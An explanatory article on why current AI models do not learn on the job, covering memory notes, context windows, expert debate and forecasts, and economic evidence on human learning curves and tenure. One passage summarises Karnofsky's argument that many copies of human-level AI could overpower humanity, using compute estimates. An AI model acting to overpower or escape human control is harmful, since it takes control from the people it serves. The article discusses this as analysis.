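# Lack of on-the-job learning as a limit on what AI instances are worth as workers

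## What does it mean that an AI instance does not learn on the job?

People get better at a job by doing it. In the first months, an employee learns how the software fits together, which customers need careful handling and which shortcuts cause trouble later. The AI models that companies now use for programming and office work mostly don't improve this way. A model normally has the same internal settings on Tuesday as it had on Monday, and what it carries over between days is mostly written notes. Researchers discuss this gap under the name "continual learning". It matters when estimating what an AI system is worth as a worker, and especially when counting AI systems as if they were workers.

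Suppose a programmer's AI coding assistant runs a project's tests on Monday and they fail. The programmer explains that the tests need a local database running first, and the assistant gets this right for the rest of the day, but neither of them writes it down. On Tuesday the programmer opens the assistant again and asks for a small change, and it runs the tests without the database. The assistant is working normally, and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, treats the situation as routine. *How Claude remembers your project*, a documentation page for Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code, advises users to write a note when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, or when they find themselves typing a correction they typed last session.

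### What survives when a session ends

A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed after release. The model takes in text and computes what should come next. The most text it can take into account at one time is its context window. Monday's correction went into the context window and did not change the weights. For the rest of the day, it was part of the text the model processed at every step, which was enough to change what the assistant did. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it is real learning, though temporary.

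The programmer was working with one instance, or running session, of the model. Thousands of other instances with identical weights may have been working for other people at the same moment, and none of them received the correction. Each instance also has a harness, the ordinary software that lets a text predictor do work. *Scaling Managed Agents*, an Anthropic engineering post about the company's hosted service for long-running agents, describes the harness as the loop that calls the model and routes its tool requests. The harness also assembles the context window, so in practice it determines what information an instance has about yesterday.

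By default, an AI instance carries nothing over from one session to the next. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes Anthropic as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Anything that survives has to be stored outside the model. The files the assistant edited on Monday are still there on Tuesday, and a record of the session may survive too. In Anthropic's hosted service, the harness writes every event to a permanent log, and a later process can fetch parts of it. But even a complete log of Monday's session doesn't help with Tuesday's tests unless something finds the relevant line and puts it in the context window.

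Notes can also carry information from one session to the next. As of June 2026, Claude Code had two kinds. People write instruction files, which load in full at the start of every session. Claude also writes notes for itself, but only when it judges that something would be useful later. The first 200 lines of its index file (or the first 25 kilobytes, if that is less) load at the start, and Claude opens more detailed files when it needs them. A correction someone makes on Monday may therefore not be in what Claude reads on Tuesday. If it is, Claude takes it into account as additional text, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not follow it strictly, especially if the instructions are vague or conflict with one another.

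Keeping Monday's session open indefinitely would not solve this problem, because a long session eventually fills the context window. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter summary so that work can continue. An instruction that the user gave only in conversation can be lost in the process. The engineers who built the hosted service make the general point that it is hard to know in advance which text later steps will need.

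### Learning as a matter of degree

Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience gained during deployment, without the loss of useful earlier abilities, and a system can have more or less of it. The most basic test is whether using the system changes anything about it in a lasting way. A coding assistant with a notes file passes that test, so it would be too strong to conclude that it learns nothing. How well it learns depends on how regularly such changes happen, how much it gets out of each experience, and how much of its earlier ability it keeps.

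People learn very efficiently. A new employee who botches one invoice for a foreign customer will often work out what kind of mistake it was and avoid similar ones afterwards. A note that records only that one invoice is a poorer lesson, even if it lasts forever. How long a lesson needs to last also depends on the work. An instance that could usefully keep three months of a project in its context window would have learned enough for a three-month project, even if it lost everything at the end.

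An AI system can also lose a lesson in two different ways. A new session returns the system to its starting state, without the lesson. Further training can overwrite the lesson, because new material changes the same weights that held the old ability. Research on neural networks had shown this by 1989, and the severe form is called catastrophic forgetting. It is one reason developers do not let a model's weights change with every conversation.

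The CLE Team, a group that built a test of learning across sequences of professional assignments, put the whole subject into one line in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026):

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights, and s stands for stored state, which is everything the harness retains outside the weights, such as notes and saved procedures. The experience available at step n is e, which consists of records of what the system did and the results, along with any feedback. U is the update procedure, which turns experience into a changed system. It has a subscript because the procedure itself can change over time, for example if an agent gets better at deciding what to write down.

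For a model with frozen weights the rule shrinks to

Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ, sₙ₊₁)

and only s moves. In the Monday case, e contains the failed test run and the programmer's explanation. With no note, s stays as it was as well, and Tuesday's assistant is the same system that made the mistake on Monday morning, give or take the randomness in its output. With a note, s gains a line. Fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model, would change θ instead. (A developer also changes θ when it releases a new model, but that update goes to every customer at once and owes little or nothing to this programmer's Monday.)

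In the shorter equation, θ never changes, so a change in s can affect the work only through the context window. The harness has to load the right note at the right time, and the unchanged model has to use it well. By contrast, an accountant who has learned to read a balance sheet does not look up a memo on how to do it. How much is lost by working from memos has to be measured, because it can't be derived from the equation. All 17 systems in the *Continual Learning Exam* ran with frozen weights, and the best cleared 47.7% of the levels, though that figure reflects the difficulty of the assignments as well as the learning.

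### Facts, skill and local knowledge

People who complain that AI does not learn on the job can have different failings in mind, and they often run them together.

One form of not learning is forgetting facts, such as that the tests need a database or that the client moved the deadline to Friday. This form, seen in the Monday case, is the mildest, because a single sentence in a notes file fixes it as long as that sentence gets loaded.

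Failing to improve a skill is a separate limitation. A programmer who has tracked down the causes of a hundred test failures can often guess the cause of the next one at a glance, but could explain only part of how. An instance that handles a hundred failures in a hundred separate sessions is no better at the next one than it was at the first, except for whatever help its notes provide. It may still be better at the task than the programmer because of its training.

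Local knowledge is what is true or useful only in one workplace, such as the oddities of its codebase, the history with a difficult supplier, or what a particular manager means by "soon". Lacking it is a different problem from forgetting, because often nobody ever stated these facts. An employee absorbs them from meetings and from seeing which pieces of work draw complaints. An instance that was never in a position to notice them has nothing to record, so a larger notes file will not help. General training cannot easily supply them either, since most of this material never appears in public text. A very capable model can partly compensate by reading a company's documents far faster than a person could, but only for what somebody wrote down.

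The Exam sorts what carries over between assignments into five forms, which match the division above fairly well. "Data Dependency" is about facts and earlier results. "Tools and Skills" and "Strategy" are about skill. "User Context", which covers preferences learned from earlier dealings with someone, is local. "Domain Knowledge" falls into more than one category because it includes professional rules and conventions, some of which a model will know from training and some of which it has to infer from the work.

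One of their tasks shows how hard these are to separate. A chip team uses an old version of an open-source processor design called Ibex, and the agent gets five assignments in a row. In the first, it compares the old version with the latest and works out which bug fixes affect the team's chips. In the third, it has to adapt those fixes to the old design, and it needs its earlier finding that one of them depends on a signal the old design does not have. Losing that finding would be a failure of memory. In the last, the agent writes up known faults for customers, with a house style guide and an earlier draft to correct, and has to rerun its earlier tests on an even older chip. Someone who had learned from the earlier assignments would be quicker and surer at the testing, and would know something about what this team cares about. Good notes from the first assignment would preserve the finding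 about the signal, but it is less clear that they would give the agent that skill or knowledge of the team.

### Why this matters for counting AI workers

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on the blog Cold Takes, makes the well-known argument that AI systems would not need to be cleverer than people to overpower humanity if there were enough of them. Karnofsky supposes that someone builds an AI system about as capable as a human and asks how many copies they could run.

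Karnofsky adapts estimates of the computing power needed to train and run such a system from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Training takes about 10³⁰ operations (single steps of arithmetic on a chip), and running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years, or it could run several hundred million copies for a year each. Karnofsky calculates that this is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and something like 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The number of copies could then grow, because they could earn money and rent more hardware.

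Later estimates do the same kind of division with real hardware. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2025, divides the roughly 19 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) that OpenAI's systems process each day by the number that corresponds to one person's working day. That number is about 240,000 if it is based on human thinking speed, and between 800,000 and 8 million if it is based on how many tokens the model GPT-5 needed for tasks that take a person an hour. Combining the two approaches, Epoch AI estimated about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents running the most capable current models,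 or billions running cheaper ones.

So the number of instances is likely to be very large, even without improvements in learning. But the division does not show that each instance can do a worker's job. Karnofsky assumes that the system can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do, and that each copy might have skills comparable to those of unusually well-paid scientists, software engineers or traders. People in those jobs have usually had time to learn on the job.

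The stipulation can be read in two ways. If "anything a person could do" includes getting better at a job over two years, then the copies are full workers and the head count stands, but the stipulation describes a system that learns in a way today's frozen models do not. If it means only that a copy can match a person on a given task, then the same calculation gives several hundred million extremely able new workers, who may know no more about the job a year later except for what is in their notes. The essay is about a hypothetical future system, so its argument does not require choosing between these readings, but anyone who applies the calculation to current models has to choose.

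Epoch AI adds that 7 million digital workers could not do the jobs of 7 million employees, because there are many tasks AI cannot yet do. But even on a task that an instance can do, it may be worth less than someone who has done that task for the same employer for some time.

AI instances are cheap to copy partly because they accumulate so little that would need copying. *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that in Anthropic's hosted service, running more agents at once just means starting more harnesses, which hold no state of their own. If one crashes, another picks up the log and continues. The engineers designed it this way so that every part could be replaced. A firm cannot do the same with an employee who has worked there for ten years, because much of what it pays for exists only in that person.

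## Why do some people call this the main limit on AI workers, and who disagrees?

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast about AI, called language models' failure to improve on the job a huge bottleneck on the way to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any job a person can do at a computer) in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025). By June 2025 he had spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools to make the podcast's automatic transcripts readable, pick out clips to post and help write essays. These short, text-only tasks should suit a language model, but Patel scored the results at five out of ten. The model did not improve from there, as a human editor would.

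### Patel's argument

The essay is informal, but its reasoning comes down to this:

- People are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. Raw intelligence matters less.
- A user can teach a model only by writing instructions for it.
- Written instructions cannot carry most of what people learn from practice.
- So a model may do many of the tasks in a job, but it cannot work as an employee.

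Patel's best-known example supports the claim about instructions. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. Suppose instead that the teacher sends each student away at the first mistake and writes instructions about what went wrong for the next student, who has to play Charlie Parker without any practice. No student will learn the saxophone this way, however much the teacher refines the instructions.

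The saxophone example makes the case look stronger than it is, because playing a saxophone is a physical skill and editing a transcript only involves text. Every student in the queue is also a beginner, whereas a model has already read more prose than any editor, so its notes only have to cover what is specific to one podcast.

Patel's own sessions are better evidence. When he wrote essays with a model, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs were bad. They became good after he rewrote a paragraph and showed it the result, but that improvement was lost when the session ended. Compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a session with a summary, also lost what had been learned. Claude Code would often undo an optimisation he had worked out with it, because the summary left out the reason for it. Patel expects summaries to do worse outside software, where less of what matters is already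 text.

He also considers fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to the higher-scoring attempts. This does change the weights, but someone has to build a practice environment and a scoring method for each piece of the work. Patel's editors instead became good by noticing small things for themselves and thinking about what the audience liked.

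Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, said on the podcast that even if AI progress stalled completely, we should expect white-collar tasks to be automated within five years, because they are valuable enough and data on them is easy enough to collect. Patel answered that if progress stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He gives no calculation for the figure, so it is best read as a measure of how far he disagrees with Bricken.

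Patel also gave dates on which he would take an even bet. He chose 2028 for an AI that does a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for invoices. He chose 2032 for an AI that learns on the job as easily and quickly as a person in any white-collar work. His test case is an AI video editor that, after six months, understands the channel, the audience and Patel's preferences as well as a human editor would. He saw no obvious way to add such learning to current models, but thought seven years was a long time in this field.

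### The dilemma about training skills in advance

Six months later, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) used this point against people who expect AGI within a few years. AI companies were buying practice environments in which models rehearse tasks such as browsing the web or building financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this rehearsal is pointless if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, since people don't need to practise on every program they might use. But if that ability is not coming soon, in Patel's view, AGI is not near either.

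Patel accepts that skills every customer needs, such as using a browser or other common tools, are cheaper to train once than to teach again at each company, but he thinks people underrate how much of most jobs is specific to one company. He describes a dinner with a biologist who had recently been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher there said that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel argues that nobody would build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for that laboratory's next small task.

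Simple arithmetic separates what is right on each side. If training a skill in advance costs C, and the skill is worth v each time somebody uses it, the training pays only when the number of uses n satisfies

n > C / v

n is enormous for web browsing, but it may be a few thousand for one laboratory's slides, and the laboratory may change its stain next year. So the dilemma fails as Patel states it. Even a model that learned as well as a person would be worth training on Excel in advance, because then each customer wouldn't have to teach it. The claim about the many small skills with low n still holds, and it was always the more important part.

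C can also fall. In a comment on Patel's June essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would solve the podcast tasks, and that an AI could run the training loop itself. No company had yet made this easy to use. If a model could set up its own training on the macrophage slides for a few dollars, Patel's example would no longer support his argument.

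Patel reads the spending on practice environments as a sign that AI companies expect on-the-job learning to stay poor. This is weak evidence, because a company can make money this year from a model that produces good slides even if it expects models to learn well on the job by 2028.

### Is it a problem of context and effort?

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the blog Interconnects, replied in August 2025 that continual learning as Patel describes it is "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". Lambert thinks it is a mistake to want models to learn as people do. He compares AI today to aviation after the Wright brothers, when engineers were no longer trying to build a bird and were working towards the 737. He argues that models already reason, though not as people do, and that systems built on them will likewise learn continually in a different way from people.

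In practice, Lambert means giving the model far more to read. He knew of nobody who had put all the relevant context of their job into a form that a model can use. Everything published on his blog, Interconnects, came to about 500,000 tokens by one model's estimate. That would fit in an existing context window, but he had never tried it. He expected models to handle this kind of material better in 2026, and by 2027 to learn in context well enough that it would feel like rapid adaptation.

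Lambert's case is strongest for people like him, whose work consists of published text with performance figures, and weaker for a manager whose preferences nobody has written down. Lambert concedes that language models are "hopeless" at continual learning without memory features and connections to people's working data, so he and Patel agree about the model on its own. They disagree about how much of a job can be given to the model as text.

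Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, goes further in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025). He argues that models stuck at roughly their 2025 level could still have a transformational impact, because firms would rebuild their work around what the models can do instead of waiting for a model that can fill a job designed for a person. He also responds to the saxophone analogy by arguing that a model's teacher can send in the same student, in the same mental state, as many times as they like. He adds that the notes can run to millions of tokens, and that the student can write programs and call in other students for parts of the piece.

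The point about the identical student is a good one, and it is easy to miss in Patel's example. Because a frozen model is the same reader every time, the teacher can write notes that address misreadings they have already seen, whereas notes for a stranger have to suit anybody. Mowshowitz asks why Patel wouldn't start every session with a collection of rewritten paragraphs, if a few are enough to show a model his style. And if Claude Code keeps undoing an optimisation, a comment in the code could explain why the optimisation is there.

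He says openly that he thinks he could make these things work with a team and some time. Patel could fairly answer that a new editor does not come with a team to teach them. But Mowshowitz replies that people are very expensive to train too. Many employees cost more than they bring in for years, and an American doctor needs college, medical school and a residency first. Firms have put nothing like that effort into teaching an AI system, partly because a better model may arrive in a few months. If progress stalled, the effort would start to be worth making. This matters for the 25% estimate because Patel supposes that progress stops but seems to assume that firms would go on using models much as they did in 2025.

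Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points to programming as a job where AI's inability to learn on the job has mattered little. In a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that the model's unfamiliarity with a codebase is not a top complaint about Claude Code. A new engineer might take six months to understand the code, while the model reads it into its context window. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that programming is unusual because the codebase serves as an external memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei answered that programming is therefore a case where everything a person would have needed to learn on the job was available to read. Both can be right, since reading can replace much of the learning where a workplace has written down what its workers need to know, but Patel doubts that many workplaces have.

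### Could the problem fall sooner than it looks?

Some of Patel's critics accept that on-the-job learning matters a great deal and dispute only how hard it is to achieve.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, commented under the June essay that he agreed with most of it. He put even odds on flexible learning of this kind by the end of 2028. He expects AI to become superhuman at programming first and then speed up AI research, so that advances that feel as if they belong in 2032 arrive much earlier. He expects a series of improvements rather than one breakthrough. In *AI 2027*, the developer fine-tunes its model every week, and eventually every day, on more and more data from real work, and a more elegant method later replaces this clumsy one.

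Patel also responds to this in his December essay. He finds it very implausible that an automated researcher could discover how to learn robustly from experience while lacking a child's basic learning abilities. He compares the plan to the old joke about the business that loses money on every sale and hopes to make it up in volume. But the comparison holds only if AI research requires a lot of on-the-job learning. Greenblatt expects AI research to be fully automated before any AI matches the best human learners. A model that has read all the published research and can run a very large number of experiments might not need to learn the way a junior researcher does.

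Greenblatt also doubts that human learning is different in kind from AI learning. His best guess is that people at work mostly notice when something went well or badly and update on it efficiently, with the brain doing something like a step of reinforcement learning. Current AI does this worse because it learns less from each example and is less reliable at judging its own work, especially once training starts to reward it for passing its own judgement. AI was improving at both. If Greenblatt is right, the gap with humans may narrow gradually, without models ever gaining continual learning in a single step.

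Amodei made a similar case in July 2025, in an interview that The Singju Post transcribed. He said reasoning had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier, but reinforcement learning overcame it once models could write down their working. He thought there was perhaps some evidence that continual learning was a similar problem. He added that AI's impact would be very large even if nobody ever solved it. Ten million Nobel-winning biologists who could not read new textbooks or take in anything new, he argued, would still make many breakthroughs.

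The case of the biologists is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI without on-the-job learning would matter little, but it doesn't do much to answer Patel, whose complaint is about employees. A discovery in biology is worth the same whichever laboratory makes it, so general knowledge is very useful there. Most office work is valuable to only one employer, so a brilliant person who can never learn what that employer wants is at a greater disadvantage than they would be in biology.

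By February 2026, Amodei saw a good chance that on-the-job learning would be solved within a year or two. Asked when Patel would have no preference between a human video editor and an AI after six months with each, he guessed one to three years, at roughly even odds. He said one possible approach was to lengthen the context window, which he called an engineering problem rather than a research problem. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026) reports that his colleague Sholto Douglas had gone further, predicting that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. Both men work for Anthropic, which benefits when customers expect rapid progress.

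### Different reasons for the same worry

The best-known researchers on Patel's side do not simply repeat his argument, and some of their reasons would stand even if his were wrong.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the field has pursued the wrong goal. He told Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that a human is not an AGI, because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning instead. He imagines the first superintelligence as something like a brilliant and eager 15-year-old who knows little and goes out to learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

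Sutskever sees a more basic problem than frozen weights, which is that models need far more examples than people do and what they learn is less robust. Evolution might explain the human advantage in seeing and walking, which our ancestors did for hundreds of millions of years, but it cannot easily explain why people are also good at learning mathematics and programming, which hardly existed until recently. Sutskever takes this as a sign that people may just have a better way of learning. If so, letting a model's weights change on the job would not be enough, because the model would still learn too little from each day's work. The AI Corner's *Ilya Sutskever’s New Playbook for AGI* reports his forecast that systems that learn like people are five to twenty years away.

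Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, objects to the phrase "continual learning" because, in his view, all learning is continual and it is the idea of a mind that stops learning that is odd. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026), Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed base this view on the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains many other agents. An agent's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation that it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. Training on simulated data doesn't remove the need to keep learning, because a simulation is always far smaller than the world. Sutton gives the example of the person across the table, whose mind no one can generate data for in advance.

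This is a good general argument that local knowledge will never run out, but it does not show that the learning has to happen in the weights, since an AI could also adjust by using notes. Javed argues for weights using the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk at all, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. Something that was true for decades has stopped being true, and their brains rebuild a skill that depended on it. It is unclear whether an office job ever demands so deep a change. Sutton is also much less pessimistic than Patel about how hard the problem is. He calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the right algorithm, and he and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to show it.

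*You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026) and the discussion below it make the most specific argument that text cannot substitute for weights. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, imagines a language model trained on data with every trace of linear algebra removed. The model is then given linear algebra textbooks in its context window and asked hard questions that go beyond them. Byrnes predicts that it will fail, however long it is allowed to reason in writing.

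His reason is based on how these models compute. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token it passes the text through a fixed stack of layers, each of which builds only on the layers below. The ideas in linear algebra also build on each other, so someone who doesn't understand matrices can't understand eigenvectors. Ideas that training has put into the weights are available from the start, but the model has to work out any that appear only in the textbook as it processes the text, and it may not have enough layers to do so. For the next token it starts again at the first layer with the same weights, and in Byrnes's phrase sees the page "with fresh eyes". A human student with the same books would take weeks, but her brain would change as she read, and sentences that had been gibberish would start to make sense.

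One commenter replied that the model's output is fed back into its first layer, so a conclusion that took every layer to reach can be the starting point for the next step. The model could write itself an explanation of matrices that it can easily absorb, keep it in context and build on it, and reinforcement learning could train it to write such explanations well. Byrnes answered that the textbook already contains good explanations, and that the model's notes only make the textbook longer. The commenter agreed that models at the time would fail the test, but thought it plausible that better ones would pass.

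Nobody had run the experiment, so this was still a disagreement between two predictions. Even if Byrnes is right, it is unclear how many jobs this affects. Learning that a client hates phone calls, or that one supplier always ships late, adds new facts to concepts the model already has. Byrnes's argument applies where a workplace has developed its own concepts that build on one another. Byrnes gives the example of a large private codebase full of interlocking oddities. This poses a problem for Amodei, who cites codebases as the place where reading works.

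### Disagreements about facts and about words

Some of this dispute is about what to call learning. Sutton says that a language model does not learn once it is in use, because its weights never change. Lambert says that language model systems will of course learn continually. They could agree on every detail of how such a system works and still disagree about this, so no experiment will settle it. *Perspectives on continual learning* (2026), a survey of AI safety researchers with a collection of other people's forecasts, includes a borderline case from the writer Dean Ball. In February 2026, Ball described how Anthropic's model Opus 4.6, starting on a new project, looked through his old projects, found a problem he had hit with the same dataset two months before, and planned around it. He struggled to see how this was not on-the-job learning. If learning means lasting improvement from experience,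 his view is reasonable, provided that the work does improve.

People also mean different things by "solved". Patel's 2032 bet is on an AI that can learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. Douglas asked only for a satisfying solution, without saying whom it must satisfy. Mowshowitz notes that "transformational" has no agreed meaning either. Patel could accept that 2025 models would change a great many tasks but still deny that they would replace most employees.

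Other disagreements are factual, and evidence could change minds. Patel and Byrnes think people can put too little of an experienced employee's knowledge into text that a model will use well, while Lambert and Mowshowitz think they can put in enough. Researchers could test this by giving agents a series of related tasks and measuring whether they improve. Patel and Kokotajlo also disagree about whether AI research itself requires on-the-job learning, and the next few years should show which of them is right.

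They also disagree about why firms had not handed more work to AI. Patel calls slow adoption an excuse. He argues that companies hire people all the time, even though hiring is slow and risky, so they would be even quicker to adopt a model that could do the job. Amodei replies that adoption is fast but not instant, because a large company has to complete legal, security and compliance reviews and then plan how to roll the tool out to thousands of developers. If Amodei is right, the fact that a firm still employs editors is only weak evidence that a model could not replace them.

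### The forecasts in December 2026

| Who | When | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | June 2025 | Even odds of human-like learning in any white-collar job | 2032 |
| Kokotajlo | June 2025 | Even odds of the same | End of 2028 |
| Lambert | August 2025 | In-context learning that feels like rapid adaptation | 2027 |
| Sutskever | November 2025 | Systems that learn like people | 2030 to 2045 |
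| Douglas | December 2025 | A satisfying solution | 2026 |
| Amodei | February 2026 | A good chance of a single model that learns on the job | 2027 or early 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | February 2026 | Skills and context are clearly good enough | End of 2026 |

Only Douglas and Mowshowitz chose dates that have nearly arrived. If a satisfying solution means a model whose weights learn from each customer's work, 2026 seems to be ending without one. All the systems in this year's *Continual Learning Exam* ran with frozen weights. Javed says the coding company Cursor is a partial exception, because it updates some of its models on data from many users at once. But he says this is little use to someone who wants to teach their own copy something specific without having to "fight with 100,000 other people" over what it learns. Mowshowitz forecast that written skills and context would prove good enough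 without any change to the weights, so frozen weights do not count against him. Whether his forecast holds depends on how much agents gain from their notes.

Patel held the same view in August 2026. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he still described continual learning as something to come, and argued that an AI cannot do a whole job as well as a person if it can only write notes from one session to the next. He returned to his saxophone analogy, now with an endless line of students outside the music hall, each passing notes to the next. Patel says no text they could write together would let the next beginner play well at the first attempt. This version matches agents more closely because the students write the notes themselves. It still leaves out Mowshowitz's point that a frozen model is the same student every time, and it still assumes a student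 who has never played.

The surveyed researchers' views were closer to Patel's than to Douglas's. Five of the seven who answered gave less than a 50% chance that continual-learning agents would be widespread within three years. Yet four of six thought it more likely than not that the first AI able to do most of the world's jobs would learn continually. The sample was very small, the organisers call the survey low-effort, and answers to each forecasting question differed by as much as 70 percentage points.

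Patel's estimate that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear is harder to check than any of the dates, because it applied only if AI progress stopped in June 2025, which did not happen. If AI takes over more office work than that in the next few years, Patel can attribute it to later models, and if it takes over less, Amodei can say that companies were slow to adopt it.

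## How much of a human worker's value comes from time on the job?

The argument that AI instances are worth less as workers because they don't learn on the job depends on how much of what employers pay human workers for builds up on the job. Economists, psychologists and AI researchers have measured this in several ways, and their estimates range from almost nothing to a factor of 18, largely because they measure different things.

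### The learning curve

The simplest measure is how much faster someone gets at repeating one task. According to EBSCO's *Learning curve theory*, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described such a curve in 1885, and in 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright observed that productivity in aircraft manufacturing improved with each doubling of output. The usual formula for the time T that the nth repetition takes is

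T(n) = a·n^(−b)

where a is the time for the first attempt and b sets how fast the time falls. Suppose it falls 20% with each doubling of experience. Then 2^(−b) = 0.8, so b = −log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.32. A clerk who needs 100 minutes for a first customs form will need 80 for the second, 64 for the fourth and 51 for the eighth. The 64th takes 26 minutes and the 1,000th about 11.

Most of the saving comes early. At one form per working day, the clerk reaches the 64th form in about three months, then needs almost four more years to save another 15 minutes per form. A task that comes up once a year, such as closing the annual accounts, reaches its eighth repetition only in the eighth year. So time in a job is a poor measure of experience unless we know how often the work repeats. A clerk who forgot everything overnight would take 100 minutes every day. The same is true of an AI model without notes, except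 that its training may have made *a*, the time the first form takes, much smaller.

According to Management And Accounting Web, Wright's original formula gives the average time over all units so far, while a later version, from a team at Stanford, gives the time for each unit. With b at 0.32, the nth unit in Wright's version soon takes only about 68% of the running average, so the 64th form on a "20% curve" would take 18 minutes in Wright's version and 26 in the Stanford version.

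The smooth curve may also come partly from averaging. *Refining the Law of Practice* describes the power law as an artefact of pooling data from people whose individual learning fits an exponential curve better, and proposes a new law that also allows for a slow start. On an exponential curve, the clerk closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap with each form and soon has almost nothing left to gain. Shape of Code's *where are we with models of human learning* (2021) adds that a complicated task contains many activities, which may improve at different rates and interfere with each other.

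### How long new hires take, and what a departure costs

For a whole job, a new hire's total output is a more useful measure. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024) studied 5,172 technical-support chat agents for a company that sells software to small American businesses. New agents resolve about 1.8 issues an hour. Eight to ten months later, those who never receive AI help resolve about 2.5, a gain of 39%. If these figures are for months one and nine, the time per issue falls about 10% each time an agent's months on the job double, half the rate in the clerk's case.

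These figures are approximate. The paper also gives an average of 1.7 for all agents who never got the tool. That is lower than the starting point of those agents' curve, so the two numbers probably come from different samples. Some of the rise may also come from weaker agents leaving, since the curve at ten months includes only people who stayed that long.

In software, the learning period varies more. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) cites an estimate that onboarding lasts from a few weeks to more than a year. The paper estimates that new hires start to produce economic value after about one month.

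When an experienced worker leaves, the firm has to pay for another learning period. Brynjolfsson and colleagues quote industry estimates that 60% of contact-centre agents leave each year, costing American firms $10,000 to $20,000 per agent. The learning curve gives a rough estimate of the lost output. If a replacement improves evenly from 1.8 to 2.5 issues an hour over nine months, the average shortfall is 0.35, or 14% of an experienced agent's rate. That adds up to about 1.3 months of an experienced agent's work, not counting managers' coaching time. A person's shortfall ends after the nine months, but a worker who never improved would stay 28% below the experienced rate.

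### Do wages rise with time at one firm?

Few employers record output as clearly as a call centre does, so economists have mostly studied pay. If years at a firm make people more productive there, wages should rise with tenure (time with the current employer). But simply comparing the wages of long-serving and newer workers is misleading, because people stay longer in jobs that suit them and pay well. A man with 15 years' tenure may have earned more than his colleagues from the start.

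In *Do Wages Rise With Job Seniority?*, Altonji and Shakotko (1985) separated the effect of tenure from fixed differences between workers and jobs. They compared a worker's tenure at each point in a job with that worker's average tenure over the whole job. In a ten-year job, the difference runs from about minus five to plus five years. It averages zero in every job, good or bad, so it cannot be correlated with anything fixed about the worker or the match. They found that tenure itself had only a small effect on wages. General experience and moving to better jobs explained most wage growth over a career.

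Robert Topel reached a very different figure in 1991, estimating that ten years of tenure raise wages by about 25%. Each year in a job adds a year of both tenure and general experience, so wage growth within a job combines the two effects. Topel estimated the effect of experience alone by comparing the starting wages of new hires, who have no tenure but different amounts of experience. He then subtracted that effect from wage growth within jobs to get the effect of tenure.

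Altonji and Williams (2005), in *Do Wages Rise with Job Seniority?*, used similar data to find out why the results differed. The difference came partly from Topel matching wages from one year with tenure from another, and partly from how he removed the general trend in wages and from the choice of method. They estimated that ten years of tenure raised wages by about 12% (0.11 on a logarithmic scale), compared with Altonji and Shakotko's estimate of about 7% (0.066). They thought even 12% was probably too high because of the wage measure all three studies used.

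Economists still disagree about how much tenure raises wages. In *Returns to Tenure*, Theodoropoulos and Singleton (2026) compared 47 studies and found that estimates of the gain from up to ten years of tenure range from close to zero to nearly 30%. They then applied several methods to one set of British payroll records with about 671,000 yearly observations. An approach like Altonji and Shakotko's gave a gain of about 7% after ten years. Topel's method had produced the large American estimate, but a method they adapted partly from it gave no gain distinguishable from zero in the British data. Other work they review suggests that standard methods underestimate the effect, because a firm that is doing well raises pay and hires at the same time, which lowers its average tenure just when wages are rising. Correcting for this raised estimates by 20 to 40% in German and Portuguese data.

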